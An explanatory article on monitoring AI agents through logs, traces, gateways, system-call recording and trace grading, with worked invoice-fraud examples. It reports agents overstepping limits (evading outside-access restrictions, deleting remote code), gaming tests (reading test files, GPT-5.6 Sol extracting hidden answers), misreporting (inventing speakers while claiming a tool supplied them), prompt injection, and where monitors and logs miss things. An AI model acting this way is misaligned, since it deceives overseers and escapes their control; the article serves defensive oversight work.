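# Monitoring AI agents through behaviour, traces and intent

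## What an agent does and what there is to monitor

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. While a chatbot only produces an answer, an agent built on the same model can search a mailbox, edit files, run programs or pay a bill, and it may take hundreds of such steps before it reports back. Monitoring an agent means recording those steps, judging them and, where necessary, stopping them. An agent has already changed things in the world by the time it gives its final answer, so checking only that answer is not enough, although it takes less work and is often sufficient for a chatbot.

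For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic. A tool call is one request by an agent to outside software, with its arguments and the response. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of all calls, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These ratings are rough, because Claude produced them and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones.

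People can also be involved in an agent's work without paying close attention to it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users of its programming agent, Claude Code, accept 93 per cent of the permission prompts they see. The Singapore government agency IMDA concedes in its governance framework for agents that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. Software therefore has to do most of the monitoring.

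### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as working in a loop: it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats, until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, put the same idea in notation:

$$a_t = \pi(h_t, G)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, usually a tool call, and $G$ is the goal. The history $h_t = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$ contains every earlier action $a_i$ together with the observation $o_i$ that came back from it. The policy $\pi$ is whatever turns history and goal into the next action. In practice that means the model plus its harness, the surrounding software that supplies instructions, calls the model and passes on its requests. (Liu and colleagues add a third argument for the set of available tools, which drops out as long as the tools stay the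 same.)

This simple formula explains much of why agents are hard to monitor. Each observation enters the history, so one odd response at step 3 can affect every action from step 4 onwards. The formula also separates $G$ from $h_t$, but a language model has no such separation, because it receives the instruction, the tool responses and its own notes all as text. It may therefore treat a sentence in an email as an order rather than as information.

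In an invented example, a company tells its accounts agent to pay one supplier's March invoices, up to 5,000 euros each. The agent searches the mailbox ($a_1$), which returns four invoices and another attachment ($o_1$). It opens the attachment ($a_2$) and finds a notice with a new bank account for the supplier ($o_2$). It then pays the four invoices, each below the limit, into the new account ($a_3$ to $a_6$). In its final report, the agent states that it paid four invoices.

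The agent's report is true. A more careful tester would also check the state of the world, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) recommends. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the tester checks whether the database holds a reservation. That check does not help much here, because the payment system does hold four payments for the right amounts. Only a test that compares the account number with the one on file would fail. The notice may have come from a thief, or the supplier may really have changed banks. The agent never found out which, and nobody had authorised it to decide.

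### Runs, sessions, traces and who can see them

A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final result. A session is a continuous period of work under one conversation or job identifier and may hold several runs. For example, the accounts agent might pay March's invoices and then answer a query about February's. The trace is the ordered record of a run: instructions, model calls, tool calls, responses and, where available, the model's reasoning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, record the trace as a repeating sequence of reasoning, action and observation, built from timed and linked entries called spans.

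A monitor may not have access to the full record of what an agent does. Liu and colleagues designed their detector to work from tool calls alone, collected at the gateway between agent and tools, because confidentiality often prevents access to an agent's prompts and reasoning. A monitor may also be unable to tell which requests belong to the same session. Anthropic can link requests from start to finish in Claude Code, its own product, but it has no reliable way to group the requests that other companies' agents send to its models, so it had to study each of those agents' tool calls in isolation.

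*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for closing such gaps. It defines visibility as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them, and it assesses three measures for getting that information.

Agent identifiers mark an agent's outputs so that others can tell that an agent is involved, or which one. An identifier on a request to a bank could be as simple as a line in the request's header. It could also point to an "agent card" listing the agent's permissions, goal, user and the company that operates it. In the invoice case, the bank would learn that software had sent the payments and could refuse them if the agent lacked some security guarantee.

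Real-time monitoring analyses activity as it happens and can interrupt it. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing a significant action until the user confirms it, much as banks suspend an account on suspicion of fraud. Real-time monitoring requires no stored record, which matters to business customers who do not want their data kept. But the monitor has to assess each action immediately, so Chan and colleagues expect it to work best for breaches of clear rules.

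The third measure, activity logging, keeps selected inputs and outputs for later investigation. It is the only one of the three suited to harm that shows up slowly. Different parties see different parts of an agent's activity, so the operator of the accounts agent can see the attachment and the payments, while the bank sees only the four transfers. Logs can also expose the agent's users, since a detailed record of what someone's agent does all day is close to a record of that person's day. Chan and colleagues therefore want log collection and access to depend on the level of risk, and they did not call for immediate adoption. They also note that their scheme does not cover people who run downloadable models on their own hardware, where there is no operator to carry out these measures.

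Part of the proposal is now ordinary practice. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default on most of its plans for a classifier to check tool calls in place of the user (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

### From testing to retirement

What there is to monitor changes as an agent moves through several stages. In testing, developers run it on prepared tasks. In limited release, a small group uses it for real work under close watch. It then enters ordinary use. It may also be changed by a new model, tool, instruction or permission, any of which can alter what it does next even if its name stays the same. Retirement ends its use but not necessarily its effects. Chan and colleagues note that harm may surface after an agent has stopped, or that a user may start a successor with the same inputs and memory, so logs may need to be kept after the agent is retired. Computer Weekly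 reported that Singapore's framework calls for baseline testing and continuous monitoring at every stage.

Testing alone is not enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal release of a model built to work alone for very long periods, during which staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can stop it, and then restored limited access.

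### Where trouble comes from

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. Careless errors occur when an agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by deleting a shared resource that it mistook for its own test copy. An agent can also exceed the limits set for it while pursuing its task, even when no attacker is involved and it understands the goal.

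Official descriptions make similar distinctions. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates attacks on a model from the risk that an uncompromised model does damage anyway. *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published by NCSC-NZ and written jointly by cyber agencies from five countries, also treats threats to an agent separately from risks in its own behaviour. In March 2026 Anthropic added the possibility of a model with a goal of its own, but wrote that it did not then see this in practice. Its incident log did contain cases of overeager help. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote copies of code, and another attempted changes to a live database.

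Real cases do not always fit a single category. OpenAI's long-running model was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. Contributors to the public benchmark it was working on are asked to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model got round its restrictions on outside access to follow that request. It overran its limits, but it was prompted to do so by a document that no attacker had written. In the invoice example, the agent fell for a planted instruction if the notice is a fraud, but was merely careless in not checking if the notice is genuine.

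### Three questions about the same run

Monitoring consists of three tasks. Behavioural analytics checks whether an agent's behaviour is unusual by comparing it with a learned picture of what the agent normally does. Trace inspection examines what happened and why. Intent tracking checks whether the agent's actions serve what authorised people asked for.

The three methods give different results for the accounts agent. Behavioural analytics would probably flag the new account if the agent had paid this supplier into the old one for a year. It might miss the change if suppliers send new details every month, and it would also flag an honest change of bank. Trace inspection can follow the account number from the payments back to the attachment, which explains the run but does not yet show that the agent did anything wrong. Intent tracking compares the payments with the instruction. The agent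 kept to the limit of 5,000 euros, but authority to pay a supplier does not obviously include authority to change the account that receives the money.

How unusual a run is doesn't determine whether it is proper. For example, if an agent has overstepped its permissions every week since its release, overstepping is normal behaviour for that agent but still wrong.

When a monitor can detect a problem also varies. *AgentSpy* (2026), which describes a rule-based system for observing agents, distinguishes what a run should do (obligations) from what it must never do (prohibitions). A monitor can catch a payment of 6,000 euros when the agent requests it, but can confirm whether the agent has paid all the March invoices only when the run ends. In a long run, each step can look acceptable even when the sequence does not. OpenAI therefore wants monitors to address the question "what outcome is this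 sequence of actions working toward?"

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor examines 1,010 runs, of which 10 are harmful.

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 980 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, here 8/10 or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, 20/1,000 or 2 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 8/28 or about 29 per cent, so a reviewer who opens every flagged run will find nothing wrong in most of them. If there were 100 harmful runs instead of 10, the same monitor would flag 80 harmful runs and 20 harmless ones, and precision would rise to 80 per cent. Test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful runs than real traffic does, so precision measured on a test set is a poor estimate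 of precision in use.

Many monitors give each run a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a run is flagged. AUROC measures how well the scores separate harmful runs from harmless ones without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Suppose two harmful runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare harm is, a monitor with a high AUROC can still have poor precision.

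*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) uses AUROC to compare monitors on AgentDojo, a public test set with planted instructions. A monitor that saw the user's request and the full run scored 0.843, and 0.949 when it also had a structured profile of the agent's purpose, authorised workflows and limits. The judging model was GPT-4o, which is old by 2026 standards, and a stronger model might need the profile less. Still, the gap is some evidence that a record of what an agent did is not enough to judge whether it should have done it.

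Published rates also depend on what the testers count. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent per action for its Claude Code classifier, measured on 10,000 real tool calls. If errors were independent, a run of 200 such actions would have about a 55 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, which is why the agent looks for another route when an action is blocked, and the run continues. The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its authority, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The software developer Simon Willison, discussing Anthropic's newer tests in August 2026, pointed out that 11 per cent of harmful actions would still have gone through.

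## Recording what an agent does

Behavioural analytics, trace inspection and intent tracking all rely on a record of the agent's activity, and none can recover what the record leaves out. Developers can collect it inside the agent's software, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the underlying operating system. Where they collect it determines how much of a run a monitor can examine and how far anyone can trust the record if the agent misbehaves.

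### Inside the agent framework

Developers usually build the harness with a framework, a software library that already contains the agent loop. Instrumentation is extra code that writes a log entry whenever the agent calls a model or a tool. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a Python package that adds this code without requiring developers to change the agent. The package replaces each of the agent's public methods with a wrapper that writes a start entry with a summary of the arguments, runs the original method, and then writes a second entry with the duration and either a summary of the result or the error.

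AgentTrace sorts its entries into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers the agent's method calls and their timing. The cognitive surface covers prompts, responses and any passage of a response that the model marks as reasoning, a plan or a reflection. The contextual surface covers traffic with outside systems such as databases and websites. AgentTrace captures this traffic by patching the common Python libraries that handle it. Entries on all three surfaces carry the same trace identifier, so an investigator can match a passage of reasoning to the database query that followed it.

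Of the capture points, instrumentation provides the most context. For the accounts agent, it could record the original instruction, the text of the notice and whatever the model wrote about which account to use. But instrumentation records only the code it wraps. If the agent runs a script, the log contains the command and its output, but not the files the script opened. The model's reasoning may also be missing, because some providers return it only in encrypted form.

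The wrapper runs in the same process as the agent, so an agent with permission to run code or edit files there may be able to change the wrapper or its log. AgentTrace's logger only appends to its files, but this doesn't restrict other programs with access to the same disk. If AgentTrace cannot send entries to an outside server, it keeps them in the local files and lets the agent continue. This avoids stopping work during an outage, but it leaves the only copy of those entries where the agent may be able to change it. AlSayyad and colleagues expect low overhead because a successful call normally writes just two entries and the export runs in the background. They report no measurements of overhead or of how much activity the package captures.

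Agent frameworks represent tool calls differently, which makes their logs hard to compare. A2E, the auditing engine by Wang and colleagues, handles this with a three-part monitor. One part translates each framework's events, another classifies them as agent, chain, model call, tool or skill, and the last adds start and end times, status and a link to the previous operation. Adding a new framework requires only a new translator. The monitor sits between a task layer, which pairs any of 23 benchmarks with any of nine frameworks, and an evaluation layer, which scores the traces. The traces stay in a database, so researchers can apply a new measure to old runs without repeating them.

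The results suggest that a trace should identify the framework as well as the model. With the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, success on τ-bench, a test of tool use in conversation, ranged from 35 per cent in one framework to 85 per cent in another. In a case study, two frameworks failed the same programming task. One run stopped after six commands that only inspected the files, while the other repaired and installed the software but ran out of time before the final tests. Wang and colleagues designed A2E to compare agents on benchmarks, so we can't tell from these findings how well its traces would expose harm in ordinary use.

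### At the gateway

A gateway is a separate program that passes requests from the agent to its tools and logs each request and response. Many tools now accept requests in a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so one gateway can cover a large number of them. In the invoice example, the gateway would log the amount and account number of each payment, but it would log the user's instruction and the model's reasoning only if calls to the model also passed through it.

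Tools built into the harness, such as a command line, may bypass the gateway. In *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, Khare discusses this problem for his own open-source recorder, also named AgentTrace but unrelated to the package above. It can collect events from the host application, an MCP gateway or wrapped Python functions. He writes that "none of them can record an event they never receive."

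An agent cannot rewrite the gateway's log if the gateway runs on another machine where the agent has no login. The agent may still be able to reach the same tool by another route. Operators can close off most such routes by storing the tools' passwords only at the gateway and blocking the agent's other network connections. The gateway can also refuse a call before it takes effect, which is impossible with a log that arrives afterwards.

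### In the operating system

A program must make a request to the operating system, called a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. *AgentSpy* runs an agent in a small virtual machine, isolated from the host computer, and records the system calls and network connections of the agent and of every program it starts.

Recording system calls captures activity inside a single tool call. In one run, an agent used a short piece of code to check a bibliography. The agent's own trace recorded this as one action, but the system calls showed 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications, to look up seven titles. AgentSpy also describes a malicious script that uploads a user's private keys and then performs the check the user wanted. The agent's trace shows one successful command, while the system calls show which key file the script opened and which host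 it contacted.

System calls show little about what an agent's actions mean. AgentSpy logs that a program opened a file, but leaves out the frequent calls that read from it afterwards. A payment to the supplier and a payment to a thief would look almost identical, because both are connections to the same payment service. An agent that runs as an ordinary user cannot tamper with the system's log without first getting administrator rights inside the virtual machine, and AgentSpy has rules that flag attempts to do so.

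AgentSpy compares runs by counting the commands, files and hosts that each one used. For runs $a$ and $b$ and one type of resource $T$, their similarity is:

$$S_T = \frac{\sum_{i} \min(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_{i} \max(x_i, y_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of resource $i$ among all uses of that type of resource in run $a$, and $y_i$ is its share in run $b$. Suppose run $a$ makes half its connections to a mail server and half to a bank, while run $b$ makes half to the mail server, a quarter to the bank and a quarter to a file-sharing site. The minimums add up to 0.75 and the maximums to 1.25, so the similarity is 0.6. AgentSpy averages this figure over the three types of resource and all pairs of runs in a set.

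The researchers ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. In 92.2 per cent of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar to each other than a set that included runs of another task. This was a fairly easy test because the other runs came from the task with the least similar documentation. Two of the researchers also inspected 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test. In 16 of them, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task. In six of the 88, an agent read the benchmark's test files.

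AgentSpy checks each system call against fixed security rules, such as bans on opening private keys or contacting unlisted hosts. The researchers planted one attack from each of five categories and ran each five times, alongside 25 runs without a planted instruction. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these. It missed all four cases in which a script added a new destination to the settings for sharing code, because the change stayed inside the agent's permitted folder and sent no data. AgentSpy raised no alerts in the 32 runs without a completed attack, but a monitor with a 9 per cent false-positive rate would do the same about one time in twenty.

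Recording made no significant difference to running time, but the same agent's speed varied so much between runs that comparing ten runs with recording to ten without could have detected only a large slowdown.

The table shows what each capture point would typically record in the invoice example if a helper script, invented here, also copied the invoices to an outside website.

| Event | Agent framework | Gateway | Operating system |
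|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens the notice | Text of the notice, if content capture is on | Request and returned text | Connection to the mail server |
| Model settles on the new account | Reasoning, if the provider returns it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Agent sends a payment | Amount and account number | Amount and account number | Connection to the payment service |
| Script copies the invoices | The command that started the script | Nothing, if the script connects directly | Files opened and website contacted |

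The system-level log makes up for the greatest weaknesses of the other two, so an operator who has the resources for it has good reason to combine all three. Combining them requires a way to tell which entries belong together.

### Spans and parent links

A span is a timed entry in a trace. Each span has its own identifier, the trace's identifier, a start and end time, and a status. Every span except the top one also has the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. The tree below shows the spans the invoice run might produce, including those from the payment service.

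```
Trace T1
01 invoke_agent accounts-agent                 parent: none
├── 02 chat model-x                            parent: 01
├── 03 execute_tool search_mailbox             parent: 01
├── 04 chat model-x                            parent: 01
├── 05 execute_tool open_attachment            parent: 01
├── 06 chat model-x                            parent: 01
├── 07 execute_tool send_payment (invoice 1)   parent: 01
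│   └── 08 create_transfer (payment service)   parent: 07
├── 09 execute_tool send_payment (invoice 2)   parent: 01
│   └── 10 create_transfer (payment service)   parent: 09
├── 11 execute_tool send_payment (invoice 3)   parent: 01
│   └── 12 create_transfer (payment service)   parent: 11
├── 13 execute_tool send_payment (invoice 4)   parent: 01
│   └── 14 create_transfer (payment service)   parent: 13
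└── 15 chat model-x (final report)             parent: 01
```

Spans 08, 10, 12 and 14 come from a different computer. They can join the tree only if the agent's software sends the trace identifier and the current span's identifier with each payment request, normally in a header. The payment service then copies the trace identifier into its own span and records the agent's span as the parent. This is called propagation, and the W3C Trace Context web standard defines the header's format. According to AWS's *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems*, teams often fail to pass the header between agents and end up with trace fragments they can't reassemble. A company can fix this in its own systems, but an outside bank may ignore the header or not share its spans. A later section covers the further difficulties of linking several agents or sessions.

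A parent link shows which operation started another, but it doesn't fully explain cause. The fraudulent account number entered the run in the result of span 05 and left it in the arguments of spans 07, 09, 11 and 13. No parent link connects these spans. To trace the number, an investigator would have to find it in both the result and the arguments, which is possible only if the trace kept the message contents.

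The tree also doesn't show timing directly, because branches can run at once. OpenAI's *Tracing* documents a recorded example in which a main agent delegated work to two others. They took 24 and 21 seconds, partly at the same time, within a total of 97 seconds. OpenAI assembles these traces only after each cycle of work ends, so they suit later investigation. Interrupting an agent requires the separate stream of live events.

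### A common vocabulary

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains widely used formats for sending traces between systems. It also publishes naming conventions so that different products use the same name for the same event. The names in the span tree follow two of its drafts. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends "invoke_agent" followed by the agent's name, and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends the operation followed by the model.

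These conventions are unfinished. The old page for OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now contains only a notice that they have moved to a separate repository. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that the move came with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions. The last copy before the move has the status "Development", which means that names may still change. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for the software vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) found the same status in the new repository and no official release as of 21 August.

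Products therefore use different versions. Groves (2026), an engineer at Datadog, described teams that believed they were following version 1.37 but were sending older or non-standard data. He also pointed out that OpenInference, the tracing format on which A2E builds, is presented as compatible with OpenTelemetry but does not use its names for generative AI. A monitor that searches for "execute_tool" would miss the tool calls in such a trace because they are recorded under another name. Until the conventions are stable, operators should record which version each agent uses and run a known tool call through the whole system to check that it arrives.

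Under the drafts, instrumentation leaves out the system instructions and message history unless someone chooses to record them. This protects privacy, but a trace can fully meet the conventions and still lack the text of the notice.

### Protecting the log and finding its gaps

A log is weak evidence against an agent that can edit it. The usual remedy is to send entries straight to separate storage, with credentials that let the agent's machine add entries but not change or delete them. AWS warns that editable logs are weaker evidence, and for agents that need a strong audit trail it recommends a storage mode that locks records against change for a set period.

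A hash chain makes tampering visible. A hash function $H$ turns data of any length into a short code that changes if the data changes. The system computes a code for each entry $e_i$ from that entry and the previous code:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

If someone alters entry 5, its code and every later code no longer match. But a person who controls the whole file can alter entry 5 and recompute all the codes from that entry on. A copy of the latest code must therefore be kept somewhere that nobody who can edit the file controls.

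Neither method shows that an entry was true when it arrived or that every event produced an entry. Khare separates the questions "Did someone change a captured event?" and "Did the adapter capture every important event?", and a hash chain addresses only the first. A recorder may have started late, a program may have run outside its view, or a network fault may have dropped an entry before it reached storage. An empty field can also mislead, since a blank token count in OpenAI's traces means the number is unknown, not zero.

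Khare proposes marking each important fact as observed, inferred, missing, truncated, redacted, reconstructed or unknown. For example, if a log contains the line "Test suite passed", a reviewer needs to know whether the recorder captured the test command and its exit code or copied the claim from the agent's own summary. His tool does not yet have such labels throughout, and they would help only with gaps that the recorder can recognise.

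Operators can find gaps in a trace by comparing independent records. If the gateway logged four payments and the bank statement lists five, something bypassed the gateway. Operators can also number the entries in order to detect any lost in transit, and have the recorder send a regular signal so that they can tell an idle agent from a broken log. Without these checks, a trace that shows no payment is poor evidence that none took place.

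### Volume and sampling

Traces grow quickly. OpenAI's 97-second example has 24 spans and used 252,468 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word). Only 2,699 of these were output. The rest were input, including conversation history that a model reads again at each call. System-level logs can be even larger, and AgentSpy leaves out the most frequent calls partly to keep its logs manageable. Having a language model read the traces may also mean paying for each stored token a second time.

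One response is to keep only a sample of runs. The software can decide whether to keep a run as it starts, which uses few resources but happens before anything has gone wrong. OpenTelemetry's drafts list the details that should be available for this decision, such as the operation, the model and the server, but none of them indicates whether the run will be harmful. If an operator keeps one run in ten at random, and 10 of 1,010 runs are harmful, the chance of keeping none of the harmful ones is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent.

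Alternatively, the software can hold every trace until the run ends and then keep the unusual ones. This works well for crashes and long delays. The software would probably discard the trace of the invoice run, because every call succeeded and the agent reported no error.

For agents that can move money or delete data, it seems safer to keep a short entry for every consequential action and sample only the bulky content. Any sampling rule should keep or drop whole runs, because sampling individual spans would leave payments recorded without the agent that made them.

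### Retention and privacy

The attack that AgentSpy missed would take effect only when the agent next shared its code, perhaps weeks later. An operator who had deleted the earlier trace would struggle to explain where the new destination came from. Keeping traces for longer helps in such cases, but they can contain emails, customer records and passwords that other people may want to read, and more of this data builds up over time.

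*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop in which 30 experts discussed the conflict between auditing agents and protecting privacy. A medical agent has to be auditable, for example, but its audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. The participants favoured layered logs, in which different people can open different parts, and separate retention periods for routine data and for evidence that a regulator may need. They proposed these as directions for research and did not test them.

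Redaction, the removal of sensitive details, is the most common protection. Khare's tool looks for field names and patterns typical of passwords and access keys. He acknowledges that it can miss a secret in an unfamiliar format or remove harmless text by mistake, and that it does not clean data stored before redaction was turned on. The last limit matters most with locked storage, where an operator cannot simply delete a leaked password, so redaction has to happen before the entry is stored.

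Redaction can also destroy evidence. A filter that blanks out bank account numbers would protect the supplier but remove the only detail that distinguishes the invoice run from a proper one. A better filter would replace each account number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. The same account would always produce the same code, so a reviewer could see, without learning the number, that the payments went to an account the company had never used before. The code would still count as personal data if someone with the key could trace it to a person.

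### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires logs for high-risk systems, which include some agents. The Act has no separate category for agents, so the duties depend on what a system is for. An agent that screens job applications would normally count as high-risk, while one that only pays suppliers' invoices probably would not.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. The article sets detailed minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces. It does not require spans, the capture of reasoning or tamper-proof storage. Articles 19 and 26 require companies that provide or use high-risk systems to keep the logs for a period suited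 to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

The duties in Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the company's control. An agent may combine one company's model with another's framework and a third's tools. Jenkins and colleagues note that the logs a supervisor needs may belong to someone else. Each company could then keep all the logs the Act requires, and still no one would have a complete trace.

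None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

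## How inspecting a trace differs from checking an output

An operator with a record of a run can judge the final answer, the final state of the environment, a single action, or the whole trace. Output checking judges only the answer or the final state, while trace inspection examines the steps that led to it. A monitor that judges one action at a time can also stop an action before it takes effect.

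### Four objects of judgement

The final answer is what the agent tells its user. The accounts agent's report was true, but it didn't mention the account.

The final state is the condition of files, databases and accounts after a run. A tester who inspects it will notice the changed account only if they think to compare the account numbers with the company's supplier register, and by then the money has gone. The final state also doesn't show where the new number came from.

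A payment request looks valid on its own if the amount is below the limit. A monitor that can check the account number against the supplier register would detect an unfamiliar account and could refuse the payment.

Judging actions separately works less well when the fault lies in how they fit together. A 2026 talk hosted by the conference organiser AI Engineer gives an example. A user asks for an investment report on Tesla, one agent researches the inventor Nikola Tesla, and another writes an investment case from the results. Neither the research nor the writing is bad in itself.

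The whole trace shows where the number came from. It also shows that the agent never looked up the supplier in the register or asked its user about the change. An inspector can learn all this without having expected a changed account.

| Object of judgement | Does it reveal the changed account? | When can a monitor judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | No | After the run |
| Final state | Yes, if the test compares account numbers | After the payments |
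| Single action | Yes, if the monitor can consult the register | Before each payment |
| Whole trace | Yes, along with where the number came from | After the run, or up to the latest step during it |

### Rules written in advance

The simplest way to inspect a trace is to write rules for what it must or must not contain and have a program check the trace against them. A rule can require a step, such as looking up a supplier before paying. It can also forbid a sequence, such as opening an attachment from outside the company and then changing payment details without a person's approval in between. A data-flow rule limits where a piece of information may come from or go.

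"No payment to an account absent from the supplier register" is a data-flow rule. It can be written as:

$$\text{for every } p \in P(T): \quad \mathrm{account}(p) \in R_0(\mathrm{supplier}(p))$$

Here $P(T)$ is the set of payment requests in trace $T$, and $R_0(s)$ is the set of accounts that the register listed for supplier $s$ before the run began. The rule has to use this earlier version of the register, because otherwise an agent could satisfy the rule by copying the new account number into the register before paying.

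Suppose the register lists one account for the supplier, ending in 4417, but the notice gives one ending in 9020. The checking program collects the four payment spans, 07, 09, 11 and 13. For span 07, it looks up the supplier in the register and reports a violation because the payment went to 9020 instead of 4417. The other three payments fail the same way. The program can then search the earlier tool responses for 9020 and find it in span 05, the opened attachment. If the gateway runs the same rule, it can refuse the payment in span 07 before any money moves.

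A supplier's genuine change of bank would also break the rule, but a person can then confirm the change with the supplier and update the register so that the payment passes.

A rule that the agent must take a step is weaker than a rule that it must use the data the step returns. If the agent looked up the supplier, found 4417 and paid 9020 anyway, it would still have completed the required step. *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026), from the software company Sentry, describes a similar problem in a Sentry developer's agent that helped people plan their visit to a conference. When asked about famous speakers, the agent called its only data tool and then named Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and a person who does not exist. It insisted that the names came from the tool. The trace showed a successful tool call, but the tool had returned only the conference's subject tracks and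 no speakers.

The developer's remedy was a data-flow rule that every person named in an answer must appear in the tool's response or the speaker database. An ordinary program can check this without a language model. But the developer wrote the rule only after reading the trace, and admits that nobody thinks of such a check on the first day. Developers can find some of these failures earlier by asking the agent questions that its data cannot answer.

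*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses two kinds of rule. A single-event rule checks one action, while a sequence rule also checks for earlier events, such as access to sensitive data before an outgoing transfer. In the paper's tests, the rules skipped several actions that a language model flagged when it examined everything. One was a Python call that wasn't on the rules' keyword list, and two were browser clicks that the log identified only by the page element's number. The payment rule has the same weakness. If the accounts agent paid through the bank's website, the trace might contain a click on "element 31" and no payment request for the rule to check.

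### Trace grading

Some expectations, such as that the agent should choose a sensible tool, are hard to write as rules. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes trace grading as "assigning structured scores or labels to an agent's trace" to assess correctness, quality or adherence to expectations. The grader, which is the logic that produces a score, can be a fixed rule or a language model with written criteria. Anthropic notes that one task can have several graders.

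OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows* suggests using trace grading to find out whether an agent picked the right tool, handed work to another agent when it should have, or violated an instruction or safety policy. Developers first read a representative trace, then write a grader and run it on a selection of others. They can also grade many runs before and after changing a prompt to check whether the agent's work got better or worse. OpenAI contrasts this with black-box evaluation, which gives developers less information about why an agent succeeded or failed.

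Wang and colleagues found some evidence that grading an agent's steps provides information that final scores lack. They ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in nine frameworks and averaged the results over 23 benchmarks. Average correctness ranged from about 0.42 to 0.77 across the frameworks, while several measures of planning, tool use and efficiency varied more widely. The measures are not directly comparable, so a wider range doesn't make a measure more important.

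A grader depends on its criteria as much as a rule does. If the grader's only criterion is the accounts agent's instruction to pay the March invoices within the limit, the grader may well pass the run. The criteria also need to prohibit unapproved changes to a supplier's account.

OpenAI is retiring Evals, the platform in which it offered these graders. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the platform becomes read-only on 31 October 2026 and is scheduled to shut down on 30 November. OpenAI directs developers to Promptfoo, a separate tool that keeps the grading criteria in a file developers can store with their code.

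### What a passed test can hide

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much can depend on the path the model takes. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

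The model often succeeded by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

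| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Every row covers the same runs, yet the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. A program that scores only the outcome would produce the highest estimate, because it would count every passed test as a success. It can't distinguish a solution from a stolen answer, since both can pass the same tests.

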